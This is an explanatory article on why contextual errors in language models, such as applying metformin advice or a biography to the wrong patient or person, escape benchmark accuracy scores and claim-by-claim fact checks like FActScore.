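# Why hallucinations survive benchmarks: contextual errors and the limits of accuracy scores

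## What is a contextual error, and how does a benchmark turn answers into a score?

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. People ask these models about medicine, law, history and other subjects, and the models sometimes give fluent but false answers, which researchers call hallucinations. Developers and academics measure how often this happens with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a fixed way of grading the answers. Some false answers go undetected because they are contextual errors, in which the model answers a question about one person, patient, period or legal system with a fact that is true of another.

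Metformin, for example, is a tablet that lowers blood sugar and a usual first drug for type 2 diabetes, though American guidelines stopped naming it as the preferred one in 2022, according to *Trends in Pharmacological Treatment of Patients With New Onset Type 2 Diabetes*. NICE's *Initial medicines* (2026), part of England's official treatment guideline, pairs it with a second drug as the initial treatment for adults with no other relevant illness. But the kidneys clear metformin from the body, and if they work badly, it can build up and raise the risk of lactic acidosis, an excess of acid in the blood that has killed patients. Doctors gauge kidney function by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), in millilitres per minute for a standard body size. The US drug label, A-S Medication Solutions' *METFORMIN HYDROCHLORIDE tablets, for oral use* (2026), rules metformin out below an eGFR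 of 30 and advises against starting it between 30 and 45.

"Start metformin" is sound advice for a diabetic patient with an eGFR of 90 but bad advice for one with an eGFR of 22, for whom NICE recommends a different pair of drugs. The facts about metformin are the same for both patients, but the case differs. A case is the particular person, document, place or time to which an answer is meant to apply. The eGFR is the deciding detail, which is the fact about a case that changes which answer is right.

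### Hallucinations and contextual errors

A hallucination here is a plausible statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or not supported by the source it should rest on. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each kind. In the first, a model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and names Haruki Murakami, which is false because Jon Fosse won. In the second, a model summarises an article about a company that missed its revenue forecast and writes that the company beat it. This contradicts the supplied source, so a reader can spot the error by checking the article, without knowing anything else about the company.

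The two standards can also conflict. Suppose a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no address. The reply is true of the world but contradicts the passage.

A contextual error is an answer that would be right for some other case but is wrong for the case in question. The phrase is older than language models. PSNet's *Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care* (2011), an entry on a US government patient-safety site, summarises a 2010 study that used it for doctors who overlook a patient's circumstances, and Li, Reis and colleagues (2025), in *One Patient, Many Contexts*, carried it over to medical AI. Outside medicine the same thing happens in several common forms:

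- Wrong person of the same name. "Michael Jordan won six NBA championships" is true of the basketball player and false of Michael I. Jordan, the machine-learning researcher.
- Wrong patient group. The US label allows adults up to 2,550 mg of metformin a day but stops at 2,000 mg for children. A model that gives the adult figure to a child's parent has quoted a real limit for the wrong patient.
- Wrong date or version. Until 2016, as *Lactic acidosis incidence with metformin in patients with type 2 diabetes* recounts, US labels ruled the drug out by a blood marker, creatinine, at 1.5 mg/dL for men and 1.4 for women. The US drug regulator, the FDA (2016), then ordered new labels. A model that repeats the creatinine rule today is describing a label that no longer exists.
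- Wrong jurisdiction. American states run their own elections, so the papers that suffice for a voter in one state may not suffice in the next. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, wrote test questions of this sort, such as whether a voter needs ID in Arizona.

These forms overlap, and a single detail may not be enough to settle the answer. Even the metformin threshold depends on place and date. The US label forbids the drug at an eGFR of 25, while the *Caring for Australians and New Zealanders with kidney Impairment guidelines commentary* describes a standard of care in which doctors adjust the dose below 30 and stop the drug only below 15. In 2018, an eGFR of 50 ruled out metformin in Japan but not in the United States. *Prescription trend and lactic acidosis in patients prescribed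 metformin* reports that Japan excluded patients with moderately reduced kidney function until June 2019, about three years after the United States and the European Union had dropped that restriction.

### Correctness belongs to a pair

Correctness is a property of the pair (answer, case), so an answer is neither right nor wrong until the case is specified. Let correct(a, c) equal 1 if answer a is right for case c, and 0 if it is wrong. If a is "start metformin", the value is 1 for the patient with an eGFR of 90 and 0 for the patient with an eGFR of 22.

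An answer a is then a contextual error for case c when correct(a, c) = 0 but correct(a, c′) = 1 for some other case c′. Here c′ must be a real case that somebody might have asked the same question about. For example, it can be another patient with type 2 diabetes, but not an invented world in which Murakami won the prize. If invented cases counted, almost any wrong answer would be right for one of them, so nearly every error would be contextual.

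Liu and colleagues build a similar dependence into their general definition. Their truth function takes a claim, the model's input, a reference world (whatever counts as the truth for the task) and a rule for settling conflicts between sources, then marks the claim true, false or unknown. Their reason is that a fixed answer key doesn't work for claims whose truth depends on circumstances. For instance, whether a game-playing agent can see an object may depend on whether it has already picked up a lamp.

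To show whether a model uses the details of a case, a test has to ask the same question about different cases and check whether the answer changes when it should. Many tests ask each question once, about one case, and check only the answer. Such a test can't distinguish a model that always gives the usual answer from one that read the details, as long as the usual answer is right.

### Rival definitions

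Not everyone would call all of these errors hallucinations. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent use of the word. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors. Of these, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and 4 had done so in their own work. Nineteen ranked whether the model lacks a fact or misapplies one it has as the most important question. The sample is small, but that question is very close to the one contextual errors raise.

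Definitions of hallucination differ on whether an outdated answer counts. For example, a model trained mostly on pre-2016 text might tell a doctor today that a creatinine of 1.5 rules out metformin for a man. Norman and colleagues would call this a hallucination, because they count any unqualified statement that an expert judges incoherent, incorrect or unverified. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the word only for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input. Under that definition, the creatinine answer is a failure of "factuality", a separate problem, because the training data support it. The distinction is useful to a developer, who would fix a factuality failure with newer data and a hallucination with better use of existing data, but it matters less to the patient. The definition used here follows Norman and colleagues in counting any answer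 that is false for the case and stated as fact, whatever the model learned from. It is narrower than theirs in one way, because a true statement without a citation counts only if it ought to rest on a source.

Reiter, in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, would also include any statement that leads a reader to believe something untrue, even if the statement is literally true.

An abstention is a response that declines to give a specific answer, such as "I don't know" or a request for a missing detail. It does not count as a hallucination under the definition used here. A model that is asked about starting metformin and replies "What is the patient's eGFR?" has abstained, and that may well be the best reply.

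### From answers to a score

Most benchmarks follow the same steps, whatever their subject or size. PreciseWikiQA, a HalluLens test made up of short factual questions, is a clear example.

A benchmark is made up of items, each of which is one question or task together with the standard for grading its answer. To create their items, Bang and colleagues sorted Wikipedia pages into ten levels of difficulty, drew 500 pages from each level and picked a section of each page at random. A language model then wrote a question from the section and, in a separate step, a reference answer of a word or a phrase. One of the questions is "Who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951?" When the researchers checked a subset of the reference answers, 2.8% were wrong.

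After the model under test answers all 5,000 questions, a grader, which can be a person, a program or a model, decides whether each answer counts as correct. A simple program may only measure how many words the answer shares with the reference answer, while a language model can accept a paraphrase. Grading in PreciseWikiQA first identifies the refusals, then marks the remaining answers right or wrong.

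The last step is arithmetic. Each item i gets a score sᵢ of 1 if the grader accepts the answer and 0 otherwise, and over n items

accuracy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.

Accuracy is thus the share of all items answered correctly. Wrong answers and non-answers both count as zero, so accuracy doesn't distinguish a model that answers wrongly from one that declines to answer. Among the models that Bang and colleagues tested, all from 2024 or earlier, OpenAI's GPT-4o had an accuracy of about 53% and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B about 32%. But GPT-4o declined only 4% of the questions, while Llama declined 57%. That works out to wrong answers on about 43% of all the questions for GPT-4o and about 12% for Llama, despite Llama's much lower accuracy. This is one reason some researchers want to deduct points for wrong answers.

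### Where a contextual error escapes

A model can make contextual errors that its published score doesn't reflect. The test may not elicit them, the grader may mark them correct, or they may be too few to noticeably change the average.

A test fails to elicit the error when it has no item whose answer depends on a deciding detail. Sometimes this is deliberate. Bang and colleagues required questions that need no further context, which is sensible for a test of recall but leaves little for a model to misapply. The detail is probably missing by accident more often. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, ran a classifier over four widely used question sets and found that the share of questions lacking necessary context ranged from 16% in TriviaQA to 53% in FRAMES. These figures are rough, because the classifier agreed with expert labels only 77%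 of the time. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 59% and 47% of the questions in two sets about pictures lack necessary context because their wording leaves out an attribute, a time or a place.

Each of these questions still has an answer key. The key to the question in Huang and colleagues' title is Manchester City. GPT-4o answered Leicester City and lost the mark, although "the Championship" is also the name of English football's second division and the question gives no year. On a vague question, a model can lose the mark for an answer that is right under another reading, or gain it by assuming the most common case without asking. Huang and colleagues had a model add the missing details to the vague questions from one set, HotpotQA, and GPT-4o's score on them (a measure of word overlap) rose from 34.6% to 51.8%. The rewriting model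 had seen the reference answers, so that gain is an upper bound on the effect of adding the details. If a benchmark's questions never vary the case, later analysis of the answers can't reveal a contextual error, and someone has to write new questions.

Even when a test item elicits an error, the grader can miss it. For example, the marking scheme may award the point for naming a standard first drug, even though the patient's notes give an eGFR of 22, which makes that drug unsuitable. The grader may also measure something other than the error. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) describes an experiment that removed or blurred details in users' requests to deep research agents, which are models that search for documents and write reports with citations. For many requests, losing a single key detail was enough to make the report cover less of what the user needed. Citation precision, a measure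 of how well the citations hold up, showed no significant change even when the requests were at their vaguest, so a score based only on citations would have missed the problem. Grading failures are easier to fix than items that never elicit the error, because the answers still exist and can be marked again with a better grader.

Even when the grader marks a contextual error as wrong, the average score can hide it. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 diabetes patients, metformin is right for everyone except the 20 whose eGFR is below 30. A model that recommends metformin to everyone scores 98%, though it is wrong about every patient whose kidney function rules the drug out. A second model that gets those 20 right but makes 20 harmless errors elsewhere also scores 98%. Readers need the item-by-item results to tell the two models apart. A plain mean gives every error the same weight, but Reiter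 points out that a consultation summary that wrongly says the patient is vomiting could change the treatment, while one that wrongly says the patient's wife is vomiting probably would not.

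## Why does a model apply a fact it knows to the wrong case?

A model might recommend metformin to the patient with an eGFR of 22 because its training never taught it the kidney limit. Or it might state the limit correctly when asked but still recommend the drug, because "type 2 diabetes" and "metformin" appear together so often in medical text. A benchmark that counts right and wrong answers scores both failures the same, even though they need different remedies. Better training data can supply a missing fact, but it may do little for a model that has the fact and doesn't use it.

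### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

Outside researchers can't look up what a commercial model has stored, so they infer it from the model's behaviour. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original passage up to where the fact appears and had it supply the missing piece. To check whether it could recall the fact, they asked about the fact without the passage, in two wordings and in both directions, for example where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model had to answer all four questions correctly in most of its attempts.

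The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages but directly recalled only 63.3% of those, compared with 84.6% for the most-visited pages. "Thinking", in which a model writes out intermediate text before it answers, recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models built for it could not recall directly. However, *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that false facts in the intermediate text make the final answer less likely to be right. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) warns against taking a wrong answer as proof that the fact is absent, since the model may produce the right answer only rarely.

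When a model fails to recall the right answer, it makes a contextual error only if it gives another case's answer. It may instead say that it doesn't know, or make up a name that belongs to nobody.

### How a competing association wins

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to choose between the musicians Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The prompt described somebody associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars. Both men fit the record label, but Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart. The model chose Clapton, who would have been the right answer if the prompt had said "was associated" instead of "was not associated".

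Their proposed explanation has four steps:

1. Each phrase in the prompt activates associations that the model learned in training.
2. "Warner Bros. Records" fits both men, but if the training text links the label more strongly to Clapton, the phrase favours him.
3. The clause about the All-Stars favours Stewart, as long as the model brings in the fact that Clapton was associated with them.
4. The answer with the stronger combined support wins. If the record label outweighs the clause, the model answers "Clapton", even if it would answer a direct question about Clapton and the All-Stars correctly.

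The paper uses the word "key" for whatever leads a model to a particular fact. Let R be the key that leads to the right answer, W the key that leads to the wrong one, and q the wording of the question. Then

P(right answer) / P(wrong answer) ∝ [π(R) / π(W)] × [P(q | R) / P(q | W)],

where π is how common a key was in training and P(q | R) is how strongly the wording is tied to key R. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the wrong key was four times as common in training but the wording fits the right key three times as well. The odds are then ¼ × 3 = ¾, and the model leans towards the wrong answer. The formula assumes that the rest of the prompt favours neither key and that the model's associations mirror the frequencies in its training text. Nobody has measured these quantities directly in a commercial model.

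An experiment supports the part about frequency. Tong and colleagues invented 50 pairs of people, trained three small open models further on facts about them, and varied how often a fact true of both people in a pair appeared with one of them. The more often the fact appeared with one person, the more the model preferred that person when the fact came up in a question. The effect was about ten times as steep in Ministral-3 as in Llama-3.2.

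Strong associations are not a fault in themselves. When the researchers neutralised single keywords in questions about scientists, the model's preference between the two candidates shifted about as much when its original answer was right as when it was wrong. The answer seems to depend on which candidate the associations favour and whether anything in the prompt outweighs them. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) gives a similar account, in which the associations of every phrase add up and an error often arises because a single trigger phrase dominates.

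### Knowledge overshadowing

Other researchers had already described much the same effect under the name "knowledge overshadowing", in which common knowledge suppresses less common knowledge that shares some of its wording. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a Qwen chat model for a very famous African researcher in machine learning. Because "machine learning" overshadowed "African", the model named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian.

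To measure the effect, they trained models on artificial statements in which m examples of a common pattern competed with n examples of a rarer one. They then recorded how often a model gave the common answer to the rare question, divided by how often it gave that answer where it belonged. This relative error rate followed

rate = α · log(m / n) + b,

where α and b are constants. Each doubling of the imbalance therefore adds the same amount to the rate. The rate rose in the same way with the size of the model and with the length of the shared wording relative to the distinguishing words. The curves from artificial data also predicted error rates in models fine-tuned on ordinary language, with an average relative error of 8%.

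The effect of length is the most worrying for contextual errors, because the detail that decides the answer is often short. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4o that the cat in Schrödinger's box was dead before the lid closed, and asked how likely it was to be alive when the box was opened. The model answered 0% when the prompt was short, but when the prompt described the apparatus at greater length, it answered 50%, the textbook answer for a cat that starts out alive. If patient notes work the same way, a model is more likely to overlook an eGFR of 22 in three pages of notes than in three lines. That is a guess from one example and some artificial data, but it is easy to test.

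### Sorting errors by what the model knew

Tong and colleagues use "context distraction" for errors in which the model would answer correctly if it relied on the right key, but the prompt makes a competing key more probable. The term describes how an error arises, whereas "contextual error" describes what is wrong with the answer. A model that never learned metformin's kidney limit can make a contextual error without being distracted. A model distracted in an arithmetic problem may produce a number that is right for no case, which is not a contextual error.

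*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) looks for context distraction with its own test, ScientistQA. Each of the 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, adds one fact that excludes one of them, and asks which person it is. Separate questions, called probes, check whether the model knows the deciding facts.

Tong and colleagues took 1,334 wrong answers and ran two checks on each. From the probabilities that the model gave to "yes" in the probes, they calculated a score from 0 to 1 for how firmly it linked the facts to the right people. They also put the original question to the model six more times, with some randomness in its answers. The two results together decided the label:

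| Label | Probe score | Wrong answers in six repeats | All errors (1,334) | Errors on "known" questions (453) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context distraction | above 0.75 | 5 or 6 | 34.71% | 56.95% |
| Unstable inference | above 0.75 | 2 to 4 | 15.29% | 26.05% |
| Knowledge deficit | 0.25 to 0.75 | any | 42.95% | 14.57% |
| Wrong knowledge | below 0.25 | any | 5.40% | 0% |
| Unclassified | above 0.75, or no valid probe | 0 or 1 | 1.65% | 2.43% |

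The last column covers questions where an earlier check had shown that the model knew the relevant facts. It still contains some knowledge deficits, because the earlier check and the probe score don't always match. Context distraction was the largest group there. The model repeated the typical error almost every time, so asking again would not have exposed it.

The cut-offs are judgement calls, and the labels are meant to describe patterns of behaviour, not proven causes. A model that has the right fact but keeps giving the wrong answer may be following a competing association, or it may handle the word "not" badly. The share ranges from 11.2% of errors on the trivia test TriviaQA to 57% on the reading test DROP, but these figures aren't fairly comparable because they rest on different kinds of probe.

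PRISM, a benchmark from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, sorts the questions instead of the answers. Its 9,448 items cover 65 tasks, and each item is meant to test one of four kinds of failure:

- Knowledge missing: the model lacks the information, for example because it is recent, private or about something fictional.
- Knowledge error: the model has stored something wrong or out of date.
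- Reasoning error: the model has the facts it needs but combines them badly.
- Instruction-following error: the model has the knowledge and the reasoning ability but breaks an explicit requirement, such as a word limit.

Of the 24 models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average error rate, at 13.9%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 14.3%. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro made the most errors on reasoning items, and most made the fewest on items about missing knowledge. Reducing one kind of error could increase others. After extra training on mathematical reasoning, the error rate of an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 fell from 95% to 89% on the mathematics items but rose from 43% to 67% on the knowledge-error items.

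PRISM has no category for a known fact applied to the wrong case. It classifies "entity-identity confusion", in which a model transfers what it knows about one person to another of the same name, as a knowledge error. A model that credits Michael I. Jordan with six NBA championships would fall into this category, even if it can describe both men accurately when asked about each. Overlooking a patient's eGFR could count as a reasoning error. PRISM labels each question by what it was designed to test, but a model can fail for some other reason. Separate probes, like those in ScientistQA, give better evidence about a particular error, but someone has to write them for every question.

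### When the misleading cue is a supplied document

The competing fact can also come from a document in the prompt. Many systems search for relevant text and add it to the prompt, and the search may return the dosing page for adults when the patient is a child. The model's answer then depends partly on whether it relies on that page or on what it learned in training.

Experiments have found models both following false information in a prompt and relying on their own knowledge instead, and the set-up seems to explain much of the disagreement. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models a sentence containing a false answer, such as the wrong director for a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the false answer 98–99% of the time. When the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation, the rate fell to about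 85% for Claude and 84% for GPT-5.5. When the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge, all three adopted the false answer only 6–12% of the time. The study is by a single independent researcher and most of its questions concern films and books, but the differences are very large.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote paper, reports that supplied text influenced models least on facts that change over time or are in dispute. Yet an up-to-date document is most useful for those facts, for example, when regulators have revised a drug label.

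Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, studied whether a model's design affects how readily it adopts misleading text. Most language models use attention, a mechanism that lets them draw directly on any earlier word in the text. Mamba models instead carry forward a running summary. The researchers compared five Mamba models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, to attention-based Pythia models of similar size trained on the same data. They placed a false statement about a well-known fact, such as the capital of Australia, among true statements on other subjects, then asked the models about that fact.

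In the four larger pairs, the attention model repeated the falsehood more often. At 2.8 billion parameters Pythia did so on 650 of 666 items and Mamba on 566, and at 1.4 billion the counts were 648 and 186. The gap remained when the researchers looked only at facts that both models knew. The larger Mamba models could also usually read a planted fact that they didn't already know, although at 2.8 billion parameters that check rests on just eight facts. (The smallest models often failed to read the text at all, so the authors don't interpret that pair.)

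Recall without supplied text did not change. Each of the largest models correctly answered 3 of 200 difficult factual questions, but with scores that low, the test could have missed a modest difference. The two designs also differ in ways other than attention.

However, the prompts included worked examples telling the models to answer only from the text. A model that repeated the falsehood was therefore following the instruction, and Mamba, strictly speaking, failed to follow it when it gave true answers. The experiment is good evidence that design affects how much a model relies on the text rather than its memory, but weaker evidence that attention makes models less accurate.

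In a second experiment, Sadi and colleagues took 111 answers in which a larger, instruction-trained model had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. When they replaced that first wrong fact with the correct one and let the model continue, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But replacing it with a different wrong fact worked about as well, and when asked the questions afresh, the model answered only 2 of the 111 correctly. The questions were about obscure facts, which training text covers thinly. The model mostly didn't know the answers, so its early mistake wasn't usually what kept it from giving them.

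Memory can also affect how well a model reads a passage, even when the model doesn't answer from memory. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia passages with invented ones and kept the questions the same. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the details, all nine models did worse on the invented versions, and one model's score on one type of question fell by 15.7 percentage points. Yet the models rarely gave the answer from the real passage, so a model that misreads an unfamiliar case is not necessarily substituting a familiar one.

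Researchers have also looked inside models for the conflict between memory and the supplied text. Some early work found attention heads, small components of the attention mechanism, that seemed to favour one or the other. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reviews later findings that these heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, so adjusting a single head is unlikely to be a reliable fix.

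### How far the results extend to frontier models

The experiments that come closest to showing a cause used small open models, because researchers need to control the training or read the model's internal probabilities. This applies to the invented people, the overshadowing law, and the Pythia and Mamba pairs. The ScientistQA sorting also depends on internal probabilities. We can't assume that any of these percentages hold for frontier models, the most capable ones available. The claim that larger models overshadow more is especially hard to extend, because Zhang and colleagues established it on models with at most 13 billion parameters.

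The basic pattern does appear in much stronger models. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 on ScientistQA, each with less and more reasoning. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini, which was used to help write the questions, to 37.2% for DeepSeek without reasoning. Depending on the model and setting, 36% to 80% of the errors came on questions where the model had answered both probes correctly. With both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight combinations of model and setting produced no errors.

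More thinking cut Claude's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2% but slightly raised Gemini's. Newer models have replaced these and may well do better.

In every setting, models erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so the simplest explanation, a general preference for famous people, does not account for the errors. Hu and colleagues suspect that narrower associations are the cause, such as between a person and a particular prize or university. They could not check this because the companies don't publish the models' training data.

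Models sometimes make this mistake even when the prompt includes the deciding detail. The same researchers wrote 500 questions about everyday choices in which an obvious association points to the wrong answer. In one, an employee is reporting a toll error to payroll. Payroll scans receipts, while the toll agency wants the original for a refund, and the question is what to give payroll. A model answered "the original", which should go to the toll agency instead. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. Because the questions were designed to elicit these errors, the rates don't show how often they occur in ordinary use.

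With less thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both probes correctly but chose the wrong scientist on about 424 of the 2,925 full questions, or 14.5%. On a benchmark made up only of the probes, the model would have scored full marks for all of those. Similarly, a model can correctly answer a question about metformin's kidney limit and still recommend the drug to a patient with an eGFR of 22 in their notes.

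## How can a text be false when each fact in it checks out?

A long answer, such as a biography or a summary of a patient's notes, is hard to mark as simply right or wrong because it usually mixes true and false statements. The common solution is to split the text into small claims, check each one separately and report the share that are correct. This works well for finding invented facts. But a text can also mislead by combining true facts about different people, or by putting true events in the wrong order, and a claim-by-claim check can give such a text a perfect score.

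### Scoring a text one fact at a time

The best-known method of this kind is FActScore. Min, Krishna and colleagues (*FACTSCORE*, 2023) tested it by asking three commercial models to write biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Annotators split each biography into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. Other annotators then checked each fact against Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant.

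For a text y with a list of atomic facts A and a trusted source C, the score is

f(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σ 1[C supports a],

where the sum runs over every fact a in A, |A| is the number of facts, and 1[…] equals 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 if it does not. If Wikipedia supports 20 of the 30 facts in a biography, the biography scores 66.7%. A model's FActScore is its average over the prompts that it answered, so abstentions don't count against it. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, the ChatGPT of early 2023 scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%.

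Min and colleagues chose such small units because even a single sentence was often only partly true. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a text with two-thirds of its facts right and a text with a tenth of them right would both get zero.

The method assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia meet these conditions fairly well. Min and colleagues also warned that the score may not suit human writing that deceives by implication. A model can also mislead this way, without any intent to deceive.

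### Two men called Dick Hanley

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a biography of Dick Hanley written by Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from Meta. The biography gives his birth year as 1936 and his death year as 1970. Wikipedia has pages on two men of that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and a figure in American football who died in 1970. A reader would conclude that a swimmer died in his thirties, which is true of neither man. But each fact in the biography is supported by some Wikipedia page, so its FActScore is 100%.

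FActScore checks whether each fact is true of somebody, but a reader assumes that all the facts are true of the same person. The Hanley biography passes FActScore's check even though no one person fits all its facts.

Another biography starts with the explorer John Hemming, born in Vancouver in 1935. It then gives him the school of a second John Hemming and the physics degree of a third. This one also has a FActScore of 100%, but it scores only 71% on D-FActScore, a revised measure that Chiang and Lee designed to catch such mixtures. The revision makes two changes:

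1. It groups the facts before checking them. Two facts go into the same group if a reader with no other knowledge would think they were about the same person.
2. It checks each group against one entity only. The grader finds the Wikipedia page that best fits the group, and no other page counts as support.

If the facts fall into groups A₁, A₂ and so on, and Cᵢ is the page chosen for group i, then

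D(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σᵢ Σ 1[Cᵢ supports a],

where the inner sum runs over the facts in group i. Hanley's two dates would form one group. Each man's page supports one date, so a biography containing only those dates would score 50%.

A text that clearly distinguishes people with the same name scores the same on both measures. For example, one paragraph described two men named Joseph F. Smith, a church president and a congressman from Pennsylvania. It made clear that they were different people, and it scored 87% on both.

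To see how often models mix people up, Chiang and Lee took 500 random names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a name. Each name belonged to 4.6 entities on average. A search tool fetched five Wikipedia passages for each name, and the model had to write a biography from those passages alone. The passages kept their page titles, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", so the prompt often contained the detail needed to tell the people apart.

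Three freelance fact-checkers marked 100 biographies from each of three models. They first decided how many people each text seemed to describe, without looking anything up, and then matched each of those people to a Wikipedia page. The results were:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People the text seems to describe | People the facts come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
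| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The two open models often mixed people up, and their scores fell by roughly 8% to 16%. Llama's biographies almost always read as if about one person, but on average they combined facts about 1.7 people. The revised measure also put Tulu ahead of Llama, reversing their FActScore order. Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages, which gave it a high FActScore, while Tulu copied less but separated the people better. ChatGPT did far better than either because it usually wrote about several people and made clear which was which.

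Chiang and Lee also built an automatic version, in which GPT-3.5 sorted the facts into groups. On the same Llama biographies, the gap between the two measures was 8.9 points with the automatic version and 16.4 with human annotators, so the automatic version missed nearly half of the gap. On all 500 names, its D-FActScores for the 70-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama were almost the same, at 86.4% and 86.0%.

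D-FActScore can also miss errors, because it checks a group of facts against the person who fits them best, who may not be the person the user had in mind. If somebody asks about the swimmer and gets a fully accurate biography of the football figure, the score is 100%. That didn't matter in this experiment, because the prompts gave only a name and anyone with that name was an acceptable subject. But for most contextual errors the user has a particular case in mind, so the grader would have to specify that case in advance.

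These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models date from 2023, and apparently no one has published a rerun on models from 2025 or 2026. The ScientistQA results with both profiles in the prompt suggest that current models would probably do much better.

The mistake still happens in products that people use. In December 2025 a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after reading a false claim that he had convictions for sexual offences. Google's AI-generated search summary had blended his biography with that of another man with the same last name, according to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025). MacIsaac has since sued Google for at least $1.5 million, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*, but no court has yet tested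 his claims. His case shows that the error can do serious harm, but one case can't show how common it is.

Similar confusions can arise when a model acts for a user instead of writing text. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes test tasks in which several people share a name or a document exists in several versions. The most serious outcomes on its risk scale include deleting or cancelling the wrong item.

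### How much context should a claim carry?

Another way to catch the Hanley error is to rewrite each claim to include its context before checking it. "Dick Hanley died in 1970" becomes "Dick Hanley, the swimmer, died in 1970", and the football figure's page no longer supports it. Researchers call this step decontextualisation, because the new claim can be understood outside its original context. It is hard to decide how much context to add.

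Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, discuss a claim that "she" won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships, where "she" is Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" isn't enough, because a page about a different Ann Jansson might support the claim. Adding "the Swedish footballer" identifies her. Also adding her date of birth and club makes the claim harder to verify, since few documents about her include all of those details. A checker might then reject a true claim because the source doesn't give her date of birth.

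One proposal is to add just enough to a claim to make it unambiguous. The best rewording is the unambiguous one that the most documents fully support. The rule also applies to places. "All taxes must be paid by April 15" needs "in the US", because without it the claim is false for most of the world.

Gunjal and Durrett measured both risks. To measure the risk of adding too little context, they took 726 claims from Chiang and Lee's annotated biographies and had a small model check them against the pages of everyone with the relevant name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and, for supported claims, was based on the right person's page. Accuracy was 68.7% for the bare atomic facts and 73.4% to 76.2% for three methods of adding context.

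When the checker saw only the bare facts, it wrongly accepted about 78% of the claims that annotators had marked as unsupported. The best of the three methods for adding context only lowered this to about 61%.

In a separate test, rewriting claims with a restrictive prompt added a needless detail to 1.7% of them, while a looser prompt did so to 9.6%. Such a detail could cause a true claim to fail verification. For instance, "The album was released in 2018" might become a claim about a *compilation* album, which a source that gives only the date would not fully support. A biography contains dozens of facts, so even a low rate can produce an error or two in each text.

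Whether a claim has enough context is hard to judge just by reading it. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, argue that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict. Suppose John Smith said on a podcast about electric vehicles that he supports government regulations, but he has opposed regulation in healthcare. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a checker that finds his healthcare remarks will call it false, even though the original sentence was true. "The court" that halted the Florida recount looks vague but can only be the US Supreme Court, so naming it would not change the verdict.

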